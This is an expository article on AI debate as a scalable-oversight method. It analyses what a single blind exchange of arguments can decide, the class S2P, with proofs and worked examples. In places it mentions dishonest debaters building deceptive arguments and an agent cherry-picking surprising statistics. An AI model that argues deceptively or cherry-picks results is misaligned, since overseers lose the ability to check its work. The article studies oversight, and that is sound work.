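# What AI debate can decide when each side submits one argument and neither can reply

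## AI debate and the classes used to measure it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who is weaker than either of them, normally a human, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, hoping that systems trained to win such contests would learn to tell the truth and expose each other's errors. Most versions let the debaters answer one another over several turns. In the simplest version, each side submits one argument without seeing the other's, and the judge decides from the two. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives an exact limit on what this version can decide, at least with an idealised judge. The terms used to state that limit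 are mostly those Irving and colleagues used for longer debates.

### Judging what one could not have produced

A system can learn some tasks by imitating people who demonstrate them. Other tasks are hard to perform but easy to grade, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Grading becomes unreliable when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the grader to notice, even with an explanation.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. With no instruction against it, the agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subpopulations and write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly. Expert review can also be expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes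 a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. An expert would have to read an entire contract to produce one training label. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

Board games suggest a way out. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, recommends a move, a novice has no means of judging it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first can answer, and so on to the end of the game, where the novice only has to see who has the higher score. Irving and colleagues wanted the same thing for questions in ordinary language. Their game runs as follows:

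1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and names the winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debate trains the systems. After training, a system can stop at step 2 and just answer. Whether the training produces honest answers depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that Irving and colleagues make central to their proposal and regard as an empirical matter.

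"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the season or the merits of Hawaii. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters always pick the strongest statement available, the judge can learn from the outcome of that one path what the whole tree would have shown.

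### Replacing the human with an algorithm

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, because nobody can prove a theorem about what a human will believe. The algorithm can be any that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and here it represents a judge who reasons correctly but cannot search through an astronomical number of possibilities.

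The debaters, by contrast, have unlimited computing power. This assumption isolates the judge by ruling out errors caused by a debater failing to find the best argument. The set-up long predates AI debate, and Li and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on machines that alternate between two opposed players.

Real systems do not have unlimited computing power, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption that debaters do too strong. A limited debater may be unable to refute a dishonest argument in any reasonable time, even if its opponent needed little computation to build the argument and the debater can determine that the conclusion is wrong. Limits can also hurt the dishonest debater, who may fail to find the most deceptive argument. So results for unlimited debaters, whether they favor the honest side or the dishonest one, do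 not automatically apply to limited debaters.

### The ladder from P to PSPACE

The judge is a fixed algorithm H that reads a question q and any statements the debaters have submitted, then returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each debate format settles a certain class of yes-or-no questions correctly when both sides play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues arrange these classes by the number of statements. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

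| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A claim and a reply | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Sigma-2 |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | Sigma-n |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | the same pattern, at that length | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone. NP contains those whose yes-answers have a short proof that the judge can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the standard example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if somebody names the 300, the judge only has to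 look up 44,850 pairs. When no such group exists, nobody knows a comparably short proof of that.

The next class adds an opponent. Suppose the question is whether a smaller electronic circuit can do the same job as a given one. Alice, arguing for yes, presents a smaller circuit. The judge cannot test it on every input, since the number of inputs doubles with each additional input wire. But if Alice's circuit is wrong, Bob, arguing for no, can name an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and the judge can run both on it. If both sides play their best, Alice wins exactly when a smaller equivalent circuit exists. The questions that can be settled this way, with the yes-side speaking first, form the class Sigma-2. If the no-side speaks first, the class is Pi-2.

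Longer fixed sequences of alternating statements give Sigma-3, Sigma-4 and so on, and together these classes make up the polynomial hierarchy. For each class, the number of statements stays the same however long the question is. If the number can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after polynomially many statements if both sides play optimally. Debate of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through the tree of all possible debates one branch at a time, reusing the same memory.

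Counting primes shows how a weak judge can decide a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some 100-bit number, a range of about 10³⁰ candidates. She also states how many are in the lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests that number for primality. The same halving works for any long deterministic computation. Alice states what the machine's memory holds at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. A computation with polynomial memory runs for at most exponentially many steps unless it repeats itself, so polynomially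 many halvings are enough.

Toda proved that every question in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting the solutions of NP problems, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes. A debate long enough to count these solutions can therefore settle any question that a debate with a fixed number of statements can. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also shows that the judge need only read a number of transcript bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

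Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may not find a winning strategy for the truthful side even if one exists. They also doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and expect AI's advantage over people to lie mostly in facts it has learned about the world. These seem fair objections to using the theorem to predict what AI debate will achieve. They are weaker objections to using the ladder of classes to compare debate formats, because that comparison keeps the debaters' powers the same and changes only the rules.

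### What "believed larger" means

Each class on the ladder contains the one before it, since a judge can always ignore an extra statement. Nobody has proved that any class is strictly larger than the one before it, or even that the two ends, P and PSPACE, are different. Irving and colleagues write that the class of counting problems is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but that is also unproven. Comparisons between debate formats therefore rely on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

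If P equaled NP, the hierarchy would collapse. The judge could work out alone whether the last speaker has a winning statement, so the last statement would be unnecessary. The same reasoning would then apply to the statement before it, and so on, until the judge needed no debaters for any question in the hierarchy. This reasoning fails for debates whose length grows with the question, because each removal can make the judge's work polynomially longer and the increases compound. The hierarchy would collapse less drastically if one level equaled the next, since every higher level would then equal it too. If the hierarchy does not collapse, PSPACE strictly contains the class of questions that debates with any fixed number of statements can decide.

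Most theorists are confident of this, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger relative of P ≠ NP that many researchers had taken for granted. In late November the two companies each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% and that the new proof had raised it to 96%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) felt that a proof of P ≠ NP itself was "not far". Computational Complexity, in the post with the Facebook example, advised readers not to expect one soon.

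The claim that the polynomial hierarchy never collapses is stronger than P ≠ NP, so nobody can consistently be more confident of it than of P ≠ NP. A weaker assumption is enough to separate a single exchange from PSPACE, namely that the hierarchy does not collapse to its second level.

### Three formats, and the problem of who speaks first

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate in a way that covers all the formats. A debate has k rounds, and both debaters send a message in each round. Each message may depend on the question and on everything sent in earlier rounds, but not on the opponent's message in the same round. When k = 1, the debaters submit one argument each, simultaneously, and neither knows anything of the other's argument. Two rounds give a sequential exchange of claim and reply if one debater stays silent in the first round and the other in the second. Debates with many rounds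 reach PSPACE.

AI researchers introduced simultaneous statements for fairness, because speaking order can decide a debate. Irving and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only the pixels the debaters revealed, one per turn. One debater argued for the correct digit, and the other tried to make the judge pick a wrong one. With four pixels in total, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when the liar moved first but only 51.0% when the honest debater did. When the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won 86.7% of games moving second and 83.8% moving first. The second mover has an advantage in this game because it can always ignore the opponent's last move and play whatever plan would have won moving first.

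One remedy that Irving and colleagues proposed was to have both debaters speak at the same time in every step, which makes the game symmetric. They also considered playing each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading, and giving one side a handicap, as in Go. Simultaneous moves make good play harder to define. When players alternate and see everything, one can find a best move at each point by working backwards from the last statement. If they move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, there may be no single best move, only a best way of choosing at random. Optimal play is then replaced by general Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Irving and colleagues warned that such a game may be noisier or harder to learn. Their proposal kept the later steps, so a debater who could not answer a statement at once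 could still answer it in the next step, which is impossible in a single-step debate.

The class S2P measures what debate can decide when each side submits one argument and neither can reply. A question is in S2P if some polynomial-time judge always leaves the correct side an argument that wins whatever the other side submits. Canetti, in *More on BPP and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1996), and Russell and Sundaram, in *Symmetric alternation captures BPP* (1998), introduced the class independently. Their definitions differ, but Hitchcock notes in *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* that they are equivalent. Both papers were concerned with where computation with random coin flips belongs in the polynomial hierarchy, although Russell and Sundaram also credit, in their 1995 draft, a question from Uriel Feige about provers who cannot fully see each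 other's strategies.

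## What a judge can decide from two arguments written blind

Lance Fortnow's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) describes S2P as a contest between two lawyers who each submit a written argument to a judge without seeing the other's. The judge can then decide many questions on which neither lawyer could prove the case alone.

### Irrefutable arguments

Let y be the yes-side's argument and z the no-side's, so that the judge's verdict on a question q is H(q, y, z), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Strictly speaking, a complexity class contains problems, which are infinite families of similar questions, and one judge has to serve the whole family. A problem is in S2P if some polynomial-time judge H meets two conditions:

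- If the correct answer to q is yes, then ∃y ∀z: H(q, y, z) = 1.
- If the correct answer to q is no, then ∃z ∀y: H(q, y, z) = 0.

Both arguments must be shorter than some fixed polynomial in the length of q so that the judge can read them in time.

Whether the correct answer is yes or no, the side defending it has an argument that beats every argument the other side could submit. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls such an argument irrefutable. This means only that it always wins before one particular judge. It need not be a proof, and it might lose before a different judge. A debater can write it blind because it depends on the question but not on the opponent's argument. If the quantifiers were reversed, with ∀ before ∃, the correct side would only need some good answer to each opposing argument, but it would have to know which answer to use.

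The judge's possible verdicts on one question form a win table. Each column stands for an argument that the yes-side could submit, each row for one that the no-side could submit, and the cell where they meet holds the verdict. With three arguments available to each side, the table for a true question might look like this:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **z₂** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
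| **z₃** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The column under y₂ is all ones, so y₂ is irrefutable. The yes-side could also win with y₁, but only if the no-side submitted z₁. When the correct answer is no, the table has a row of all zeros instead.

No table has both a column of ones and a row of zeros, because the verdict in the cell where they cross would have to be 1 and 0 at once.

Real tables are far too big to write down. If each argument can be 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ columns and as many rows, and the judge computes only one cell. If that cell holds a 1, the judge still can't tell whether the rest of the column is also ones. The judge can rely on the 1 only by assuming that both debaters play as well as possible. Under that assumption, if the answer were no, the no-side would have submitted an irrefutable argument and the cell would hold a 0. If the no-side plays carelessly, the yes-side can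 win even when the answer is no.

*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues) treats the table as the payoff matrix of a game. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) notes that letting the debaters choose their arguments at random does not change the class, as long as the correct side still wins with high probability.

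### When one side has a proof

Every NP problem fits this format. For the question about 300 mutual Facebook friends, the judge ignores the no-side's argument and checks the yes-side's list of names. If such a group exists, the yes-side lists its members, and the column for that list is all ones. If no such group exists, every list fails the check and the whole table is zeros.

The judge can decide the opposite question, whether no such group exists, in the same way with the roles swapped. The no-side names a group if there is one, and the judge ignores the yes-side. Problems of this kind, whose no-answers have short checkable proofs, make up the class coNP. Swapping the debaters and reversing the verdict turns a judge for any S2P problem into a judge for the opposite problem. Sigma-2 does not have this symmetry unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

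The judge can also use both arguments. Suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 300 people. The yes-side can prove that there is a group of 300 by naming its members, but it has no short way to prove that there isn't a group of 301. So the judge asks the no-side to name a group of 301. The judge rules for the yes-side if it names a group of 300 and the no-side doesn't name a group of 301, and otherwise rules for the no-side. If the answer is yes, the yes-side can name 300 people and the no-side has no group of 301 to name. If the largest group is bigger than 300, the no-side wins by naming 301 people from it. If the largest group is smaller, the yes-side loses because it has no group of 300 to name.

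### The largest satisfying assignment

In that example, the judge sees no valid group of 301 and takes that as a sign that none exists. The same idea lets a judge find the best of an enormous number of options if it can check and compare them.

A logical formula has variables that can be true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each assignment can be read as a binary number. The question is whether the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1.

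Suppose a formula with variables a, b and c requires that exactly one of a and b is true, and that c is false if a is true. Of the eight possible assignments, only 100, 011 and 010 satisfy it. The largest is 100, which ends in 0, so the correct answer is no.

Each side submits an assignment. The judge discards any that does not satisfy the formula, takes the larger of those that remain and returns its last bit. If neither satisfies the formula, the judge returns 0. The table below shows the verdicts, with the five assignments that fail the formula grouped as "invalid".

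| No-side submits ↓, yes-side submits → | 100 | 011 | 010 | invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **011** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **010** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **invalid** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The no-side submits 100 and cannot lose, because the yes-side's only satisfying assignment that ends in 1 is 011, which is smaller. Without the condition on c, 101 would also satisfy the formula and be the largest satisfying assignment, so the yes-side would submit it and win every time.

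The same reasoning covers any formula. If m is the largest satisfying assignment, the side whose answer matches the last bit of m submits m. The other side cannot submit a larger satisfying assignment, so the judge returns the last bit of m. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the judge returns 0 whatever the two sides submit, which is correct because there is no largest satisfying assignment to end in 1.

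Neither side proves that m is the largest valid assignment. With 200 variables, such a proof might have to rule out more assignments than anyone could list. But if a larger valid assignment ended in the other bit, the opponent could have submitted it. The same judge can decide practical questions, such as whether the cheapest delivery route crosses a certain bridge. Each side submits a route, and the judge adds up the cost of each and checks whether the cheaper one crosses the bridge. The judge needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order.

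### Problems that P can solve with an NP oracle

An oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of a given type in one step. P with an NP oracle, written P^NP, contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by asking an oracle NP questions, choosing each question based on earlier answers. As *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026) notes, Krentel proved that deciding any single bit of the largest satisfying assignment is as hard as any problem in this class. A polynomial-time algorithm can convert any question in P^NP into a formula whose largest satisfying assignment ends in 1 exactly when the answer is yes. A judge can make this conversion and then compare two assignments as before, so S2P contains all of P^NP.

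Suppose the algorithm being converted makes k queries to the oracle. The first k variables of the formula record the oracle's answers in order, with 1 for yes. Later variables hold a proof for each yes and the steps of the computation, and the last variable holds the final result. The formula is true if the computation follows correctly from the recorded answers and every recorded yes has a valid proof.

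An assignment can satisfy the formula even if it wrongly records a no, because a recorded no needs no proof. But the largest satisfying assignment records every answer correctly. If the first answer should be yes, some satisfying assignment begins with 1, and it is larger than all those that begin with 0. If the first answer should be no, no satisfying assignment begins with 1, because there is no valid proof of a yes. So the largest one has the first answer right. That answer determines the algorithm's next query, and the same reasoning applies to the second answer, the third and so on. Since all the oracle's answers are right, the final result is right too.

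Russell and Sundaram gave a more direct proof. Each side submits a full transcript of the computation, with a proof for every yes from the oracle. The judge reads the two transcripts in parallel until they disagree. The computations are identical up to that point, so the transcripts record different answers to the same oracle question, one a yes and the other a no. The judge checks the proof of the yes, and the side that supplied it wins if the proof is valid and loses otherwise. A correct transcript cannot lose, because a correct yes has a valid proof and an incorrect yes has none. If the transcripts never disagree, the judge returns their shared result.

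This resembles the halving game for long computations, in which the debaters exchange many statements to locate one disputed step. In P^NP the computation has only polynomially many steps, so each side can write all of it down and the judge can find the disputed step without help.

Russell and Sundaram's proof also works if the oracle answers S2P questions. Each side attaches an argument to every answer it records, and a side with the correct answer can attach an irrefutable one, so the judge can settle the first disagreement by comparing the two attached arguments. A polynomial-time algorithm with an S2P oracle therefore can't solve anything outside S2P. Cai showed that S2P lies inside ZPP^NP, which adds error-free randomness to P^NP, and Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, showed that it lies inside P with an oracle for approximate counting.

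### Dividing an estate

Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete*, study a practical problem in P^NP, also called Δ₂ᴾ. Several heirs must share out furniture without cutting it up. An heir's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself if she sorted the items into one bundle per heir and then took the bundle worth least to her. If there are two heirs, and Ann values the three items at 5, 4 and 3, her best split puts the first item in one bundle and the other two in the second, so her maximin share is 5. An allocation is fair in this sense if every heir gets at least her maximin share.

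Such an allocation always exists for two heirs, at least if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, but sometimes doesn't exist for larger groups. Gupta and Seetharaman proved that deciding whether a fair allocation exists is as hard as any problem in P^NP, even with five heirs. The yes-side also has no obvious way to settle the question by itself. If it proposes an allocation, checking that the allocation is fair is coNP-complete, because someone would have to rule out a better split for each heir.

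With two blind arguments, the judge's task is easy. The yes-side submits an allocation. For each heir, the no-side submits one way of splitting the items into bundles. The judge rules for yes if every heir's allocated items are worth at least as much to her as the worst bundle in her split. A fair allocation passes this test against any splits, because no split's worst bundle is worth more to an heir than her maximin share. If there is no fair allocation, the no-side can submit the split for each heir whose worst bundle is worth the most to her, and any allocation will then give at least one heir less than that bundle's worth.

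### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues used the choice of a holiday to show what a judge can decide from a claim and a reply. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice has to name the best one, since Bob can beat any other choice by naming something better. Bob does not need to hear Alice first if the question is yes-or-no, such as whether the best destination is in the United States, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. If the best destination is Alaska, Alice submits it and wins whatever Bob submits. Bob wins in the same way if the best destination is Bali.

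The judge needs only a consistent ranking that it can apply to two destinations at a time, not a score for each one. Korten and Pitassi defined a class, L2P, for the problems that such a ranking settles. It contains P^NP, and Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) show in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ* that it lies inside S2P. If every destination has a score, an algorithm with an NP oracle can find the best score by binary search, asking whether any destination scores above 50, then above 75 or 25 depending on the answer. This method doesn't work if destinations can only be compared in pairs.

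The late passport is a harder case. A judge who doesn't know that the traveller's passport will arrive too late for Bali ranks Bali above Alaska because it sounds warmer. In the original debate, Alice hears "Bali" and points out the problem. In a single simultaneous exchange, she submits "Alaska" without knowing the other answer, so she can't raise the passport problem and loses even though she is right.

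Alice could include the passport warning from the start. "Your passport won't arrive in time" rules out Bali and every other foreign destination in one sentence, and if the judge can confirm it, her argument is irrefutable again. Bob could likewise write in advance that expedited service takes only two weeks. Anticipating the other side works if a few sentences cover everything it might submit, but not if each destination has its own hidden flaw, such as a strike or a flood, and there are too many destinations for Alice to discuss. The judge then cannot tell how good a destination is from its name, and would have to search for unmentioned flaws to compare two of them. In this case, a judge who only ranks pairs of destinations cannot settle the question from blind arguments, though some other judge might.

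### When every argument loses to something

A judge's comparisons can also form a cycle. For example, each side could submit rock, paper or scissors, and the judge could return 1 if the yes-side's choice beats the no-side's. Ties go to the no-side.

| No-side submits ↓, yes-side submits → | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **paper** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **scissors** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

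Every column contains a 0 and every row contains a 1, so neither side has an irrefutable argument. A judge who produces a table like this for even one question in the family does not meet the definition of S2P. Russell and Sundaram point out that the conditions for yes and for no are not complements, since a table with no all-ones column may also have no all-zeros row. In Sigma-2 the answer is no whenever there is no all-ones column, so any polynomial-time judge defines some Sigma-2 problem, while many judges define no S2P problem.

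A circular comparison can still be part of an S2P problem if the judge uses it differently. A traveller might prefer Bali to Alaska for the warmth, Alaska to Hawaii for the quiet and Hawaii to Bali for the shorter flight. Gilboa and colleagues study whether some option beats all the others when preferences can form such circles. If there is one, the yes-side submits it. If there isn't, the no-side cannot win by submitting a single option, because any option it picks also loses to another. So the judge lets the no-side submit a short list and rules for yes only if the yes-side's option loses to nothing on the list.

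A lemma due to Erdős guarantees that a short list is enough. If there are N options, no ties, and no option that beats all the others, then there is a list of at most log₂ N + 1 options, with the logarithm rounded up, such that every option loses to something on it. Each comparison produces one win, so the average option wins (N − 1)/2 of its comparisons, and some option wins at least that many. Adding that option to the list and setting aside everything it beats removes about half the field. Repeating this with the options that remain eventually leaves only one. Some other option must beat that one, and adding the winner completes the list.

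For rock, paper and scissors, the no-side lists all three. For a thousand destinations, it needs to list at most 11, and for 2¹⁰⁰ destinations at most 101, which a polynomial-time judge can easily read.

### Being right in both speaking orders

Irving and colleagues' remedies for an unfair speaking order included simultaneous statements and holding each debate twice with the order reversed. These two remedies lead to classes of problems that may differ in size. A problem that can be settled whether the yes-side or the no-side speaks first belongs to both Sigma-2 and Pi-2, and theorists write the class of such problems as Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2.

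S2P lies inside this class. An irrefutable argument wins even if the opponent reads it before answering, so the correct side can use it in either order. The reverse also holds if both orders use the same win table. The yes-side can force a win when speaking first only if the table has an all-ones column, and the no-side only if it has an all-zeros row. A table that gives the right result in both orders therefore meets the definition of S2P. The rock-paper-scissors table doesn't meet it, because whoever speaks second wins.

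Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2 may be larger because it allows a different judge for each order. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S₂ᴾ*, writes the two conditions with separate judges, A for debates that the yes-side opens and B for debates that the no-side opens, and their rules can be unrelated. A human judge who hears both debates might well use different rules for each, because she knows who spoke last and can treat the last statement as an attempt to find fault with the one before. For example, "Your passport won't arrive in time" is a good reply to "Bali" but makes little sense as an opening.

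One could try to hold both debates at once, with each side submitting an opening for the debate it starts and a reply for the debate its opponent starts. The side with the correct answer is certain to win the debate it opens. Neither side can count on winning when it replies, because a good reply depends on an opening it has not seen. The judge may therefore find that each side has won the debate it opened, whether the answer is yes or no.

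Fortnow considers it unlikely that S2P contains all of Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Fortnow's main result is that finding an irrefutable argument for an S2P problem is as hard as any search problem that always has a solution and whose solutions an algorithm with an NP oracle can check. For NP problems, by contrast, finding a proof is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. An algorithm that can tell whether a formula has a satisfying assignment can also find one by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each step that a solution remains. If finding an irrefutable argument for an S2P problem were also no harder than deciding the answer, all of Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2 would lie inside ZPP^NP.

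Finding a winning argument can be much harder than working out which side has one. For any question in Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2, we can set up a debate in which one debater submits an answer, either yes or no, with an opening argument for it. The other debater submits an attempted refutation without seeing the answer or the argument. The correct answer always has an opening that nobody can refute, so we know in advance that the debater who answers can force a win. But to find the winning argument, that debater must first find the correct answer to the original question. This makes no difference to debaters with unlimited computing power. A debater with limited power might be able to work out which side of an S2P question is correct and still be unable to find the argument that would win.

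## When debaters choose at random and judges err

The definition of S2P requires the correct side to have an argument that wins every time. In practice, a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may submit different arguments when asked the same question twice. A human judge might also give different verdicts on the same two arguments on different days. As long as the yes-side wins clearly more often on true questions than on false ones, S2P is still the right class for such debates, and randomness does not let a single simultaneous exchange decide more.

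### The value of a game

Suppose Alaska is the best destination, and Alice argues for it. Bob can propose Bali, which has flooded, or Lisbon, where the airport is on strike. Alice has room to warn about only one, and she wins if Bob proposes that one. If she warns about Lisbon and he proposes Bali, the judge chooses Bali for its warmth. If she warns about Bali and he proposes Lisbon, the judge can't decide between Lisbon and Alaska and flips a coin. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

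| Bob proposes ↓, Alice warns about → | Bali | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| **Bali** | 1 | 0 |
| **Lisbon** | 1/2 | 1 |

Alice has no irrefutable argument. If she always warns about Bali, Bob can propose Lisbon and win half the time. If she always warns about Lisbon, he can propose Bali and win every time. She does better with a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random among several arguments. If she warns about Bali two thirds of the time and about Lisbon otherwise, she wins with probability 2/3 when Bob proposes Bali, and with probability 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 when he proposes Lisbon. Bob can prevent her from winning more often by proposing Bali a third of the time and Lisbon otherwise. The value of this game, meaning the yes-side's chance of winning when both sides choose their mixed strategies optimally, is therefore 2/3.

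Von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value: the highest chance of winning that the yes-side can guarantee itself equals the lowest chance that the no-side can hold it to. Alice could therefore tell Bob her probabilities in advance without reducing her chance of winning, as long as she did not tell him which warning she had drawn. Similarly, going second in rock, paper, scissors is no advantage to a player who hears only the first player's probabilities. If ties go to the no-side, the value of that game is 1/3 whichever side goes first.

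An S2P judge produces a game with value 1 when the answer is yes and value 0 when it is no. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes a looser standard, in which the value must be at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. The difference between these two bounds is the gap. A refereed game is a contest between two provers before a limited referee, and Ghosh and Watrous write RG(1) for the class of problems that one blind exchange can decide to this looser standard. RG(1) obviously contains S2P, but it is less obvious that the two classes are equal.

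### Short lists of arguments

An optimal mixed strategy can involve too many arguments to write down. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that a short list is nearly as good, a result that Althöfer found independently. For any ε > 0 and any k larger than ln N / (2ε²), a debater whose opponent has N possible arguments has a list of k arguments, possibly with repeats, that is good enough. By choosing uniformly at random from this list, the debater does at most ε worse than the value of the game. In the holiday game, choosing this way from the list "Bali, Bali, Lisbon" is exactly optimal for Alice.

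The proof is short:

1. Draw k arguments at random from the optimal mixed strategy and write them down as a list.
2. Fix one opposing argument. The list's average success against it is the average of k independent draws, each with an expected success of at least the value v.
3. By a standard bound on such averages, due to Hoeffding, the chance that the list falls short of v by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). For k above ln N / (2ε²), that is less than 1/N.
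4. There are N opposing arguments, so the expected number against which the list falls short is less than 1.
5. This number is always a whole number, so for at least one list it must be 0.

If each argument is 1,000 bits long, about the length of a short text message, each side has N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arguments, or roughly 10³⁰¹, and ln N is about 693. With ε = 0.1, a list of about 34,700 arguments is enough, and it takes up about four megabytes. Doubling the length of the arguments would double the number of entries needed, and halving ε would quadruple it.

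The proof doesn't show how to find the list, because drawing from the optimal strategy requires already knowing that strategy. This isn't a problem for debaters with unlimited computing power.

### From a noisy game to an S2P game

Fortnow and colleagues use these lists to remove the randomness from the debate. Each side submits its whole list instead of one argument drawn from it. The judge works out the verdict for every pair of arguments, one from each list, and rules for the yes-side if the average is above 1/2.

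Suppose the answer is yes and the original game has a value of at least 2/3. With ε = 0.1, the yes-side has a list that wins at least 56% of the time against every opposing argument. It therefore also wins at least 56% of the time on average against any list the no-side submits. Since this average is above 1/2, the yes-side's list is irrefutable before the new judge. If the answer is no, the no-side has an irrefutable list for the same reason.

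With 34,700 arguments on each side, the judge has to compute about 1.2 billion verdicts. A computer can do this, but it is far too many for a person. The proof therefore establishes what the format can decide, but it does not provide a practical way to run debates.

The new judge has to be a fixed algorithm, so it can't flip coins of its own. It can instead use a trick from Fortnow and colleagues. Each side attaches a string of bits to its argument. The judge compares the two strings bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and uses the result in place of coin flips. If either side picks its string at random, the result is random no matter what the other side attached, so neither side can bias it and the value of the game stays the same. This requires that neither debater see the other's string before choosing its own, since a debater who had seen it could produce any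 result it liked.

Fortnow and colleagues use the trick to show that S2P contains a class called MA, which Russell and Sundaram had already proved another way. MA is the version of NP in which the judge may flip coins while checking a proof and may be wrong up to a third of the time. For blind debates in general, RG(1) equals S2P. Letting the debaters, the judge, or both randomise adds no problems to the class.

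This covers a judge whose errors are random and independent from one hearing to the next. Repeating the hearing cannot remove the errors of a judge who falls for the same bad argument every time.

Fortnow and colleagues also proved a converse, that estimating a game's value is complete for promise-S2P. This means that the problem belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class reduces to it. The task is to decide, given a judge's program and a threshold u, whether the game's value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k. The reduction is easy, because an S2P judge's game has value 1 or 0, and a rough estimate is enough to tell those apart. The word "promise" means that the judge has to be right only on inputs of the two permitted kinds, and can give either verdict if the value lies between the two figures.

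They found a second complete problem, which doesn't appear to involve probability. In it, a locksmith wants a ring of k keys that together open all 2ⁿ possible locks. The judge can test any key in any lock but can't try all the locks. The promise is that either k keys are enough or no set smaller than k × n/log n will do. The yes-side submits k keys, the no-side submits a list of locks, and the judge checks whether the keys open every lock on the list.

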